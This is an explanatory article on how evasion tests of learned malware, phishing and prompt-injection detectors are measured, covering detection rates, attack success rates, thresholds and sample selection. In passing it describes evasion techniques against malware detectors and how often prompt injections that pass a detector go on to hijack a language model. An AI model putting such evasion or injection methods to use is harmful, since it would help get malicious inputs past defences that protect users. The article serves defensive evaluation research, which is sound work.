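# Why adversarial robustness results for learned security detectors depend on the baseline and the attacker's knowledge

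## What an evasion test of a learned detector measures

A learned security detector is a statistical model trained on labelled examples to distinguish malicious inputs from benign ones. Companies use these models to detect malware, hostile network traffic, phishing and, more recently, hidden instructions aimed at applications built on large language models. Attackers disguise their inputs to avoid detection. To measure how well a detector handles this, researchers run an evasion test, in which they disguise a set of malicious inputs and count how many the detector still catches. They usually report the result as a drop in detection. Whether a small drop means the detector is robust depends on how the test works.

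### From a file to a verdict

Windows programs are convenient to study because researchers have published large datasets and working detectors for them. A static detector examines a program file without running it, while a dynamic detector examines what the program does as it runs. *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) released a dataset for static detection, along with software that extracts eight groups of facts from each file. Five groups come from the file's formal structure: general properties such as size, the header fields, the functions the program imports from system libraries, the functions it exports, and the properties of its sections (the blocks that hold code and data). The other three, which require no knowledge of the format, are a count of each byte value, a joint count of byte values and local randomness, and statistics on readable strings. Lists of function names vary in length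 between programs, so the software hashes the names into a fixed number of slots (1,024 for imported functions). Every file becomes a list of numbers of the same length, called its features.

*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) lengthened the list to 2,568 numbers and trained a new model on 2.6 million files. The model consists of decision trees, added over 500 rounds so that each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Together, the trees give each file x a score f(x). The detector flags the file when f(x) ≥ θ, where θ is a threshold, and passes it otherwise. Training determines f, but a person has to choose θ. Some detectors don't use hand-built features. MalConv, a neural network that appears in many evasion tests, takes in the first two megabytes of a file's raw bytes and learns its own representation of them.

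Detectors in other fields follow the same sequence of input, score, threshold and verdict. A network intrusion detector scores traffic, for instance by the size, timing and endpoints of each connection. A phishing detector scores a message or web page by features such as its wording, links and apparent sender. A prompt-injection detector, such as the one in *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025), scores text on its way to a language model and blocks it if it appears to contain planted instructions that would override the application's own.

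Commercial malware detectors rarely consist of a single model. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (2026) describes industrial detectors as combinations of rules, static models and dynamic models, with designs that vendors keep secret. An evasion test of a single model therefore measures one component of the product a customer runs.

### Detection rate, false alarms and the operating point

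The detection rate before attack (d0) is the share of unmodified malicious samples that the detector flags. Many papers call it the true-positive rate or recall. The false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs that the detector wrongly flags. Joyce and colleagues measured a detection rate of 94.48% at a false-positive rate of 1%, on 303,000 malicious and 303,000 benign files, about nine in ten of them Windows programs. At those rates, the detector catches about 286,000 of the malicious files and wrongly flags about 3,000 of the benign ones.

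| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious files | 286,274 | 16,726 | 303,000 |
| Benign files | 3,030 | 299,970 | 303,000 |

Lowering the threshold makes the detector catch more malware but also raise more false alarms. Each setting is an operating point, which evaluators usually name by its false-positive rate. Changing the threshold alone can have a large effect on detection. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) repeats the figures that the makers of the original EMBER model claimed for it at two thresholds. It detected above 98.2% of malware at a false-positive rate under 1%, and above 92.99% at a rate under 0.1%. Prompt-injection detectors have much lower detection rates at strict settings. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, Jacob and colleagues measured 65.3% detection for their own detector and 9.4% for PromptGuard, a prominent earlier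 one.

Such losses can be worth accepting because real traffic, unlike the table, contains far more benign files than malicious ones. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) describe a detector that catches 99% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. With 100 benign inputs for every malicious one, it raises 100 false alarms for every 99 correct ones. At that ratio, the 3,030 false alarms in the table would become 303,000, more than the number of malicious files caught. Opinions differ on how low the false-positive rate should be. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, treat 0.5%, 1% and 2% as typical operating points for malware detectors, while Joyce and colleagues write that many detection tasks need rates below 0.1%.

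### The steps of a test

An evasion attack changes a malicious input so that an already trained detector classifies it as benign. A test of such an attack starts with a trained model, called the target detector, and a threshold. The evaluator should set the threshold using benign files separate from the test data. Arp and colleagues list tuning it on the test data as one of the common ways security papers get over-optimistic results.

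The evaluator then picks malicious samples and scores them unmodified. This gives the starting detection rate, d0, which therefore depends on the evaluator's choices before any attack begins. For *EXE-Bench*, a benchmark of 30 Windows malware detectors, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) took 5,000 programs and left out any whose contents a packing tool had compressed or obfuscated, since later changes might corrupt those. Li and colleagues used a stricter filter. They compared nine versions of one detector and attacked only the files that all nine already flagged, which left 270 files for August 2024 at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 97 at 0.5%. Every version therefore starts at 100% detection on the attacked files, whatever it catches in general, but the sample is made up of the most recognisable malware.

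The attacker is usually a program that the evaluator runs under stated limits on what it knows about the detector, which changes it may make, and how many resources it may use. The resource limit is called the attack budget, and evaluators count it in bytes changed, queries sent to the detector, or computing time. Ponte and colleagues allowed 500 queries per file. In one test, Li and colleagues allowed six rounds of 40 trials each and let a file grow by at most 5%.

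An evasion counts only if the modified malware still works, so the evaluator must also make sure that it does. *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware* (Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues, 2021) discusses two ways to do this. The evaluator can run each modified file in a sandbox, an isolated machine, and watch its behaviour, but this is slow when the attack makes many successive changes, and some malware recognises a sandbox and stays inactive there. Alternatively, the evaluator can permit only changes designed not to affect execution, such as adding content that the program never runs. Demetrio and colleagues chose this second method, which is much faster but relies on reasoning about the file format instead of observing each file. Other fields need an equivalent check. For example, a reworded prompt injection that no longer diverts the language model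 is a failed attack, even if the detector passes it.

Finally the evaluator scores the modified samples at the same threshold. The share of all malicious test samples that the detector still flags is the remaining detection rate, d1. Suppose a detector flags 940 of 1,000 malicious files before the attack and 705 after it. Then d0 is 94%, d1 is 70.5%, and the drop is 23.5 percentage points. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of initially detected samples that escape. If the files that the detector missed at the start stay missed, it equals

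ASR = (d0 − d1) / d0

which here gives 235/940, or 25%. Papers differ over the denominator, so a success rate quoted alone can mean several things.

### What the attacker knows and what it may change

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, divide an attacker's knowledge into the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the learned parameters, and assume that a white-box attacker has all four. They treat white-box tests as empirical upper bounds on the damage an attack can do. However, if the evaluator runs a weak attack, the test can underestimate that damage.

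An attacker with less access has two main options. In a query attack, the attacker submits inputs to the target detector and uses its scores, or only its verdicts, to guide the next change. In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares the modified input on a surrogate model, trained or obtained to stand in for the target, and then tries the result on the target. Ponte and colleagues ran both kinds. They optimised files by querying one detector, then submitted all of them to the other detectors, including those that had failed to evade the first.

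Attacks without access to the parameters are usually called "black-box", which blurs this difference. Demontis and colleagues use the term for an attacker who cannot query the target at all, while Ponte and colleagues and Li and colleagues use it for one who sees the detector's score for each submitted file. Two papers can therefore both report black-box robustness against very different attackers. The attacker's knowledge is thus a second choice that the evaluator has to spell out.

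The result also depends on what the attack changes. A feature-space attack alters the detector's numerical inputs, whether or not any working program could produce them, while a problem-space attack alters the program itself and keeps it working. An attack class here means a family of attacks that share a method, a set of permitted changes and an assumption about the attacker's access. Choosing the class is the third way the evaluator influences the result.

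Li and colleagues show how much an evasion result can depend on the attack. They tested AdvDA, a detector that is retrained at intervals to keep up with new malware. A white-box attack in feature space, which changed every input number within a small fixed limit, got all of the attacked files past the undefended detector. MalGuise, a query attack that restructures real program files while preserving what they do, got 13% past it on average. The two attacks differ in both access and the changes they allow, so the gap can't be attributed to either difference alone. MalGuise isn't simply a weak attack, since more than 90% of files escaped detection when Li and colleagues ran it against MalConv as a check. They conclude that robustness belongs to a "model-threat pairing" and not to the model alone, and their results support this.

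### Detection plotted against the attack budget

A test at one budget yields one value of d1. It cannot distinguish a detector that fails after a few changed bytes from one that holds out until the attacker has added a megabyte. A security evaluation curve can. It plots the detection rate on the vertical axis against the attack budget on the horizontal axis, starting from d0 at a budget of zero. Ponte and colleagues measure the budget ε as the smallest number of single-byte insertions, deletions and replacements that turn the original file into the modified one. For each budget,

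DR(ε) = (samples still flagged after an attack with budget ε) / (samples attacked).

They then condense the curve into a robustness score, the area under it divided by the area that perfect detection would give:

R = (1/ε_max) × ∫ DR(ε) dε, taken from 0 to ε_max,

where ε_max is the largest change that any attack in the benchmark made. They approximate the integral from a handful of attacks, the mildest of which rewrites part of an obsolete header and the heaviest of which adds megabytes of material from benign programs.

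The robustness score separates detectors that perform equally well before an attack. EMBER's decision trees and MalConv both reach an F1 score of 0.99 on ordinary test files (F1 combines missed malware and false alarms in one number, with 1 as the best value), but their robustness scores are 0.80 and 0.18. Since their F1 scores are equal, this difference must come from how they performed under attack. The area under the curve weights every byte of the attacker's budget equally, so when the budget runs to megabytes, performance in the first few kilobytes barely affects the score. Readers need the curve itself to judge how well a detector handles small, easy disguises.

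Other scores in the same benchmark are harder to interpret. BBDnn, a neural network, scores 0.79, almost level with the decision trees, but it processes only the first 100 kilobytes of a file. Ponte and colleagues acknowledge that much of the added material may have landed beyond that point. An attack designed around the short window might do better. Two variants of BBDnn, which vote over many randomly altered copies of each file, score 0.62 and 0.61. Both faced only transfer attacks, because attacking them directly would have taken too much computation. Their robustness is nearly equal, but their F1 scores on unmodified files are 0.67 and 0.98. A detector that flagged every file in this test set would get an F1 of about 0.70, and no attack would lower its detection rate.

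When one detector shows a smaller drop in detection than another, it may resist disguise better, it may have caught less to begin with, or it may have faced an attacker who knew less or used the wrong method.

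## How the detection rate before the attack changes the reported drop

An attack can lower the detection rate only by making a detector miss malware it previously caught. If the detector flagged few malicious files before the attack, the drop will be small even if it has no resistance to disguise. To tell a weak detector from a robust one, an evaluator has to track both the samples the detector flagged before the attack and those it missed.

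### How d0, d1 and ASR fit together

Suppose an evaluator tests N malicious samples. The detector flags d0 × N of them and misses (1 − d0) × N, and the attacker then modifies them all. Among the flagged samples, a share equal to the ASR escapes, so d0 × (1 − ASR) × N stay flagged. Modification can also backfire, because a change that hides one file may push another over the threshold. If r is the share of initially missed samples that the detector flags after modification, the defender gains (1 − d0) × r × N detections. Adding the two amounts and dividing by N gives

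d1 = d0(1 − ASR) + (1 − d0)r

and the absolute drop is therefore

d0 − d1 = d0 × ASR − (1 − d0)r.

The absolute drop cannot exceed d0, because ASR is at most 1 and r is at least 0. For example, among the prompt-injection detectors that Jacob and colleagues compared, an attack that defeated detection completely would lower the detection rate of their own detector by 65.3 points and that of PromptGuard by only 9.4, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

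Researchers also report the relative drop, which is the absolute drop divided by d0:

(d0 − d1) / d0 = ASR − r(1 − d0)/d0.

The relative drop in detection rate equals the ASR only if the detector flagged every sample before the attack or if r, the fraction of initially missed samples that it flags afterward, is zero. In a query attack r is usually zero, since an attacker who sees that a file already passes has no reason to change it. An attacker who modifies files without feedback will sometimes cause the detector to flag a file it had missed. The overall evasion rate, 1 − d1, counts every malicious sample that gets through, including those the detector missed before the attack.

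### Two detectors on the same 1,000 samples

Suppose two detectors are tested on the same 1,000 malicious samples. Detector A flags 950 before the attack and 600 after it. Detector B flags 600 before and 500 after. A still catches 100 more of the disguised samples than B, but its detection rate falls by 35 percentage points, while B's falls by 10. A reader who saw only the drops would think B far more robust.

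B's net loss of 100 detections can also combine losses and gains. If 130 of its 600 flagged samples escape and 30 of the 400 it had missed become detected, its ASR is 130/600, or 21.7%, and r is 30/400, or 7.5%. Its relative drop is 100/600, or 16.7%, so calculating the ASR from the two totals would understate it by five percentage points. The table assumes that none of the 50 samples A missed became detected.

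| Measure | How to calculate it | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate before attack | d0 | 95% | 60% |
| Remaining detection rate | d1 | 60% | 50% |
| Absolute drop | d0 − d1 | 35 points | 10 points |
| Relative drop | (d0 − d1)/d0 | 36.8% | 16.7% |
| ASR | escapes / samples flagged before | 36.8% | 21.7% |
| Overall evasion rate | 1 − d1 | 40% | 50% |

B's lower ASR reflects a real advantage, since a sample that B flags has a 78% chance of staying flagged after the attack, compared with 63% for A. B's weakness is the 400 samples it missed before the attack, which neither its drop in detection rate nor its ASR reflects.

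### Low baselines in measured results

Something similar happened when Li and colleagues tried to harden AdvDA against the MalGuise attack. They trained one version on disguised copies of recent malware. For a second version, they also replaced the older malware in the training data with disguised copies. The second version had the lowest ASR of all, but it flagged less than a third of unmodified malware. The last column below is an estimate, calculated as d0 × (1 − ASR) and assuming r is zero.

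| Version of AdvDA | ASR under MalGuise | d0 | Estimated d1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 12.9% | 70.3% | 61% |
| Trained on disguised recent malware | 5.1% | 70.0% | 66% |
| Trained on disguised recent and older malware | 3.2% | 31.3% | 30% |

The heavily trained version has the lowest ASR, but under attack it catches only about half as much malware as the undefended version. These estimates are rough because Li and colleagues measured ASR only on files that all the versions they compared had flagged, and the true rate over all flagged malware could be higher. The ranking of the two defended versions is more certain than the exact figures. If r is zero, the heavily trained version can't keep more than its initial 31.3% detection rate, and the other defended version would fall that low only if its ASR rose above 55%. Li and colleagues recommend the version with the 5.1% ASR.

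A detector can even have an ASR of zero and still be of little use. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, tested Android malware detectors against attacks that only add content from benign apps. Many such detectors sum the evidence from an app's features, such as the permissions it requests, so enough benign-looking additions can outweigh the malicious features. A monotone detector is constrained so that adding a feature can never lower an app's score, so an attack limited to additions cannot get a flagged app classified as benign. But benign features then no longer count as evidence that an app is harmless, which makes malware harder to tell apart from ordinary software.

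DeepDrebin+, the monotone version of a small neural network called DeepDrebin, had an ASR of zero under all five attacks, but its F1 score on unmodified apps was 13.1 out of 100, compared with 37.5 for DeepDrebin. About 9.5% of the apps in the test period were malware, so a detector that flagged every app would have scored about 17. The other monotone detectors in the comparison also had an ASR of zero, and their F1 scores ranged from 23.6 to 38.4, the score of MalSets, the design that Herzog and colleagues propose. A detector with zero ASR can therefore be nearly useless, or it can slightly outperform the unprotected DeepDrebin.

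Under attack, DRMD, a detector trained by reinforcement learning, had an ASR of 26.0%, higher than that of DeepDrebin+, but its F1 score of 32.3 was about two and a half times as high. In this test, analysts labelled 400 uncertain apps every month, including attacked ones, and each detector learned from the labels. With this retraining, ASR ranks DeepDrebin+ above DRMD, which is the wrong order for anyone who wants to catch malware. DRMD's lead depends on the retraining, however. When Herzog and colleagues kept attacked apps out of the training data, all the malware that DRMD had previously flagged evaded it under the same white-box attack.

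A low baseline makes the ASR noisy too. Some of these detectors flagged only a handful of malicious apps in a month, and Herzog and colleagues found monthly rates too unstable to average in the retraining tests. They pooled the months instead:

ASR = (escapes in all months) / (flagged malware in all months).

Suppose 2 of 4 flagged apps escape detection in one month and 10 of 100 in the next. The average of the monthly rates is 30%, because it gives both months equal weight despite their different numbers of apps. The pooled rate is 12/104, or 11.5%.

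### Success rates with different denominators

Two attack success rates are hard to compare if they have different denominators, even if each was measured carefully. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many conclusions drawn from these rates in AI red teaming, in which testers try to make AI systems misbehave, rest on apples-to-oranges comparisons or on measurements of low validity. Malware papers from 2026 use at least three denominators.

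*PhantomCall* (2026) presents a query attack that adds functions to working Windows programs, and it divides successful evasions by the number of samples the detector originally flagged. Because the test pools contain only flagged samples, d0 is 100% on the attacked set, and r has no meaning because there are no missed samples. The pool sizes still reflect the baseline detection rate. From the same collection of malware, MalConv flagged 559 files at a false-positive rate of 0.1% and 3,662 at 1%. The most successful variants of the attack had an ASR of 100% at the 0.1% setting and 99.45% at the 1% setting. Although these ASRs are nearly identical, MalConv lost 559 detections at the first setting and about 3,640 at the second. As a share of the whole collection, the drop at the 1% setting would be more than six times as large.

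*Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) calculates evasion rates by dividing by all the files submitted to the detector. The researchers trained separate detectors for three malware families and attacked each with an automated tool called MAB-malware. For the Strab family, they report an evasion rate of 77.36% against the undefended detector. The published percentages fit a test set of 53 malicious files, of which the detector flagged 47 before the attack and 41 then escaped. Three rates are reasonable for this experiment. Dividing the 41 escaped files by all 53 gives the reported 77.36%. Dividing them by the 47 files detected before the attack gives the ASR, 87.2%. If the six files that the detector missed at the start stayed missed, the overall evasion rate would be 47/53, or 88.7%.

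Under their definition, a modified file counts as a success only if the detector flagged the original. The evasion rate therefore equals d0 × ASR and, like the absolute drop, can't exceed d0. For the DCRat family, the undefended detector flagged 96% of unmodified malware, and the evasion rate was also 96%. This is consistent with every flagged file escaping detection after modification. The other 4% would then be files the detector missed before the attack, rather than modified files it still caught.

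Jurečková and colleagues also report a recall of 0.49 for DCRat on what they call an adversarial test set. This set mixes unmodified malicious files with modified ones, so the figure does not mean that the detector still catches half of the disguised malware. The numbers fit a set of 50 originals, of which the detector flags 48, and 48 modified copies, of which it flags none. Recall is then 48/98, or 0.49, while d1 is at or near zero. On a set built this way, a detector that catches everything before the attack and nothing after it would still have a recall of 0.5.

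A third choice is to leave out samples on which the attack could do nothing. In *Explainability-Guided Adversarial Attacks on Transformer-Based Malware Detectors using Control Flow Graphs*, Wheeler, Aryal and Gupta (2026) attacked a neural network that reads a program as a sequence of function calls. Their white-box attack estimates how much each call contributes to the malicious verdict and replaces those that contribute. In some samples it finds no call to replace. They call these samples unimprovable and report success rates with and without them.

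With one round of replacements and a detector trained on a small dataset, the attack succeeded in 87.72% of all attempts. Excluding the unimprovable samples, on which the attack fails, left about 2,255 of 2,500 samples on average and raised the rate to 97.24%. The gap was wider for a detector trained on a larger dataset, with rates of 61.51% and 85.40%. Wheeler and colleagues describe the rate over all attempts as the likely real-world success rate. Defenders should prefer it too, because excluding the unimprovable samples makes the detector look weaker than it was.

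Excluding unimprovable samples can also reverse the apparent effect of a stronger attack. On the larger dataset, going from three rounds to five raised the median success rate over all attempts from 69.76% to 70.96%, though with only three trials per setting, this increase may be noise. When unimprovable samples were excluded, the median rate fell from 97.00% to 88.23%, because more samples counted as improvable.

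Even the rate over all attempts may not be an ASR in the strict sense. The published procedure attacks samples whose "class" is malicious, and "class" could mean either the true label or the detector's verdict. If it means the true label, some of the successes may be files the detector already missed before the attack.

### What counts as a success

The numerator, the count of successful attacks, needs as much care as the denominator. A benign verdict from the classifier is enough for success only if no other defense could block the file. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, tested a malware classifier together with a drift detector, a second model that picks out samples unlike the training data. In their setting, a human analyst inspects the k most unusual samples and blocks any malware among them, so an attack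 succeeds only if the classifier labels the file benign and the drift detector leaves it out of those k. They set k to 500 in most experiments, out of 6,212 files in the Windows dataset and 4,103 in the Android one.

Yang and colleagues' attacker prepares a single change on surrogate models and applies it to all malware. Larger changes worked better against the classifier alone. On the Windows data, with every feature scaled from 0 to 1, increasing the limit on the change from 0.25 to 0.75 raised the success rate from 77.7% to 100% for one of the surrogates. When the classifier was combined with a drift detector called CADE, the success rate could fall as the changes grew. Yang and colleagues explain that large changes give a file feature values unlike those in the training data, which CADE is built to detect.

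The two criteria can rank attacks differently. On the Android data with that surrogate, changing 100 features instead of 50 raised success against the classifier from 72.1% to 74.3% but lowered success against the combined system. Transcendent, another drift detector, measures how far a sample lies from the boundary between benign and malicious. Large changes prepared on the same surrogate worked better against it than against CADE. Yang and colleagues also apply the change to malware that the classifier may already have missed, so their rate is closer to an overall evasion rate than to an ASR.

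Another part of the success criterion is whether the disguised input still works. In sandbox tests of the evasive files that *PhantomCall* produced, between 86% and 97% kept their original malicious behaviour, depending on the detector and threshold. The attack success rate (ASR) also counts the files that did not. If 97% of files evade detection but only 86% of those still work, the attacker gets usable malware from about 83% of the files. Wheeler and colleagues altered the sequence of calls that the detector reads but did not rebuild the programs, which they consider possible in theory but potentially difficult. Their success rates therefore count verdicts on inputs that may never become working files.

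For prompt injections the difference is much larger. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) ran injections against two language models that had no protection other than the detector, and only 41% succeeded on one model and 43% on the other. Most injections that pass a detector would therefore have done no harm. The two production detectors did not tend to catch the injections that work. Injections that they confidently passed succeeded 39% to 44% of the time, and those they caught 37% to 46%. At those rates, a detector that misses 30% of injections would let through working attacks equal to about 12% of all injections, so counting only working attacks lowers the level of risk.

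### When to use ASR and when to use d1

Li and colleagues argue for ASR because it counts only malware that the detector already flags, which separates the effect of the attack from the detector's own failures. Herzog and colleagues likewise argue that an attacker deserves no credit for malware that would have got through unmodified, so they use the F1 score to account for those misses.

This reasoning works best for comparing attacks on a single detector at a single threshold, because every attack then starts from the same flagged files and differences in ASR come from the attacks. For example, *PhantomCall* evaluates its own attack and MalGuise on the same 3,234 files that the MalGraph detector had flagged at a false-positive rate of 1%. Its own attack had an ASR of 96.94%, compared with 82.16% for MalGuise. The new attack was therefore more effective there, regardless of what share of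 all malware MalGraph catches.

Comparing ASR between detectors can mislead because each detector's ASR is computed over a different set of flagged files. In the invented example, many of the 350 additional samples that detector A catches may barely cross its threshold and take little effort to push back under it. A would then have a higher ASR partly because it catches harder cases. Testing every detector on the same samples removes part of this problem. Another check is to include only confident detections. When *PhantomCall* restricted the analysis to files that the detectors scored at 0.95 or above, ASR was still between 84.5% and 100%, so borderline files don't explain the attack's success.

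For someone defending a network, d1 is more useful than ASR for choosing between detectors at the same false-positive rate. Malware does the same damage whether the detector missed it from the start or only after it was disguised, and d1 includes both kinds of miss. It measures how much disguised malware the detector still stops, while ASR measures how likely a disguise is to get a file past a detector that would otherwise have caught it. However, d1 doesn't show why a detector fails. Detector B has a d1 of 50% mainly because it misses 40% of ordinary malware, and training it to resist disguise would leave most of its misses in place.

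Used alone, d1 also assumes that every attacker disguises every file. If only a share p of malicious files arrives disguised, the detector catches

(1 − p) × d0 + p × d1

of all malware. With the estimates for AdvDA, the undefended detector catches 70.3% when p is zero and loses about 9 points as p rises to 1. The version trained on disguised recent malware starts at 70.0% and loses less than 4. The two draw level when roughly one malicious file in twenty uses this disguise. That break-even point is imprecise, because the initial gap of 0.3 points is far smaller than the variation from month to month. The version with the lowest ASR of the three never catches up with either, whatever the value of p.

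## How the threshold, the samples and the reference detector affect comparisons

Evaluators usually compare detectors at the same false-positive rate, as in the AdvDA example, but this equalises little else. Each detector needs its own threshold to reach that rate and flags a different set of malicious files, so the attacker starts from different files in each test.

### One false-positive rate, several thresholds

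To calibrate a detector, the evaluator scores benign files that played no part in training and places the threshold so that only the desired share of them scores above it. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, a study of attacks on image classifiers, give an exact rule. They sort n benign scores from lowest to highest and, for a target rate α, use as the threshold the score in position

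k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉.

The detector flags any later input that scores above the threshold. With 5,000 benign files and a target of 1%, k is 4,951, so 49 calibration files score above the threshold. For a target of 0.1%, the evaluator needs at least 999 benign files. With fewer files, k exceeds n, and the rule sets the threshold so high that the detector flags nothing.

Small calibration sets also make the threshold imprecise. Yun and colleagues repeatedly drew calibration sets, set a threshold on each for a 5% false-positive rate, and measured the actual rates on separate images. The rates had a standard deviation of 2.00 percentage points with 100 calibration images and 0.25 points with 2,500. Li and colleagues calibrated every version of AdvDA on the same benign files, taken from the earlier of their two time periods. If they split that period's 8,000 benign files three to one between training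 and testing, as they did the malware, about 2,000 remained for calibration. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, only about ten of those files would lie above the threshold.

A threshold keeps its target false-positive rate only if later benign inputs resemble the files used to calibrate it. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports that a threshold set for a false-positive rate of 0.1% on three months of Windows files gave rates of 0.35% and 0.62% in two later months. It also describes a filter that sent 0.09% of benign files from familiar software-building tools for closer inspection, but 29.9% of those from an unfamiliar set of tools. Two detectors with the same target rate can therefore raise very different numbers of false alarms, so a comparison needs both the target rate and the rate measured on the test data.

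Even when both detectors hit the target exactly, they may flag different malware. Suppose detectors C and D each wrongly flag 1% of benign files, C at a threshold of 0.62 and D at 0.91. The table shows their scores for four malicious files.

| File | Score from C | Verdict of C | Score from D | Verdict of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | Flagged | 0.99 | Flagged |
| 2 | 0.70 | Flagged | 0.96 | Flagged |
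| 3 | 0.66 | Flagged | 0.85 | Missed |
| 4 | 0.55 | Missed | 0.97 | Flagged |

Both detectors catch three of the four files, so they have the same d0 at the same false-positive rate. But the files attacked on C include file 3, which only just crosses the threshold, while those attacked on D include file 4 instead. The difference between their attack success rates will be partly due to the different files.

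### How far a file sits from the threshold

A file's margin is its score minus the threshold, m(x) = f(x) − θ. A flagged file evades detection if the attacker's changes lower its score by more than its margin. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), a study of Android malware detection, analyzes this for a linear detector, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The attacker looks for the permitted modification that lowers the score most, using estimated weights if the real ones are unknown.

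In a linear model, each change lowers a file's score by a fixed amount. Suppose the permitted changes lower it by 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A file with a margin of 0.4, meaning its score is 0.4 above the threshold, can escape detection after one change, while a file with a margin of 0.9 needs three. If the evaluator raises the threshold by 0.45, the second file needs only one change, and the first drops out of the test because the detector no longer flags it. In decision trees and neural networks, the effect of one change depends on the others, but a file still escapes only when the total reduction exceeds its margin. Each model scores files on its own scale, so margins from different models are not directly comparable. A margin of 0.05 on detector D may be harder to remove than one of 0.35 on detector C.

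Raising the threshold therefore has two opposing effects on ASR. It shrinks the margin of every file that stays flagged, but removes the files with the smallest margins from the denominator. Which effect is larger depends on how the scores are distributed. Suppose that, of 1,000 malicious files, 100 score below 0.5, 100 between 0.5 and 0.7, 300 between 0.7 and 0.9, and 500 above 0.9, and that an attack lowers every score by 0.2. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags 900 files and 100 escape, an ASR of 11.1%. At 0.7, it flags 800 and 300 escape, an ASR of 37.5%. Raising the threshold lowers the detection rate from 90% to 80% before the attack, and from 80% to 50% after it.

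A threshold that hardly matters on ordinary files can matter a great deal under attack. The developers of PDFrate, a detector of malicious PDF files, reported that moving its threshold from 0.2 to 0.8 had a negligible effect on accuracy, since most files scored close to 0 or 1. *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) cites that result but finds that even a slight change in threshold can significantly affect how hard evasion is. An attacker who modifies a file step by step moves its score through the middle of the range, where few unmodified files score. *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that attackers can exploit the high thresholds that malware detectors often use to limit false alarms.

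### The same defence at three operating points

Li and colleagues trained AdvDA on Windows malware from March to May 2024, left out June, and simulated monthly updates. For each update, they combined the older training data with 500 labelled files from one month and tested on malware from the next, for five test months from August to December. In every month, 35% to 50% of the malware families were absent from the preceding month in the dataset. The researchers tested nine configurations for each test month, at false-positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%.

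One configuration was AdvDA without a defence. Six used DART, which trains the model on inputs altered by a white-box attack in feature space. AdvDA reads a program file as an image, and this attack can shift every pixel by up to a fixed limit, either 2 or 8 steps on a scale of 255. Li and colleagues trained three variants of DART at both limits. The "clean" variant alters only the recent training data, while "adv" and "kl" also alter the older data, each in a different way. The last two configurations were the MalGuise-trained versions described earlier, MalGuise (clean) and MalGuise (adv), the second of which also learned from disguised older malware.

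DART (clean), trained and attacked at the smaller limit, had an average ASR of 40% at a false-positive rate of 0.5%, 27% at a rate of 1%, and 18% at a rate of 2%. The same model would therefore look more than twice as resistant in a paper that reported only the 2% result as in one that reported only the 0.5% result.

The change in the threshold probably explains most of this fall. The white-box attack ignores the threshold while it alters a file, and Li and colleagues apply the threshold afterwards. The set of attacked files also changes. Any file that clears the threshold for 0.5% also clears the lower ones, so the lower thresholds only add files, which the models detected less confidently. Adding these files would normally raise ASR. ASR fell anyway, which suggests that the wider margins at the lower thresholds outweighed the effect of the added files.

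### Attacking only the files that every model detects

Li and colleagues attacked every model on the same files, a separate set for each month and false-positive rate that contained only those all nine models had flagged. If D_j is the set of files that model j flags, the shared set is

S = D_1 ∩ D_2 ∩ … ∩ D_9,

and every ASR has the size of S as its denominator. This removes the problem with files 3 and 4 in the invented example, since neither would be in the shared set. It also allows the evaluator to compare two defences file by file and count the files that escape one but not the other.

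Using a shared set makes the sample much smaller. The table lists the size of each shared set beside the number of malicious files in the dataset for that month.

| Test month, 2024 | Malicious files in dataset | Shared set at 0.5% | Shared set at 1% | Shared set at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | 1,613 | 97 | 270 | 453 |
| September | 1,337 | 54 | 188 | 317 |
| October | 1,444 | 85 | 332 | 482 |
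| November | 1,210 | 257 | 331 | 541 |
| December | 1,302 | 130 | 224 | 359 |

In September, the ASR at a false-positive rate of 0.5% is computed on about 4% of the month's malware. The shared set cannot be larger than the smallest set that any model flags, so the weakest detector limits the test for all the others. Here the weakest was MalGuise (adv), with a d0 of 31.3%. The shared sets contain about a fifth of the malware on average across the fifteen combinations of month and false-positive rate. If every file in the dataset entered the tests, the shared sets cover roughly 64% of what MalGuise (adv) detects but only 28% of what the undefended model detects, so the undefended model's ASR leaves out most of the malware that model detects.

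The shared set also depends on which models the evaluator includes. Adding a tenth model can only shrink the set or leave it unchanged. If the new model flagged 10% of the malware, the evaluator would have to recompute the other nine models' ASRs on at most that 10%, even though those models hadn't changed. For the same reason, ASRs from two papers that follow this protocol with different models aren't directly comparable, even if both papers use the same malware and the same false-positive rate.

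An evaluator can avoid this dependence by attacking every malicious sample. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) generates its gradient-based attacks from all 3,104 malicious samples in its test set. The sample stays large and does not change when the evaluator adds defences. If the evaluator also records the verdict on every file before and after modification, readers can calculate d1 for the whole set and ASR for any shared subset.

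### What a few dozen files can show

Small shared sets make ASR uncertain. Suppose 3 of September's 54 files escape. The ASR is 5.6%, but another 54 files from the same population might have given 1 escape or 7. A Wilson interval expresses this uncertainty and works reasonably well for small samples and for rates near zero. With n files, an observed rate p and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

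[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

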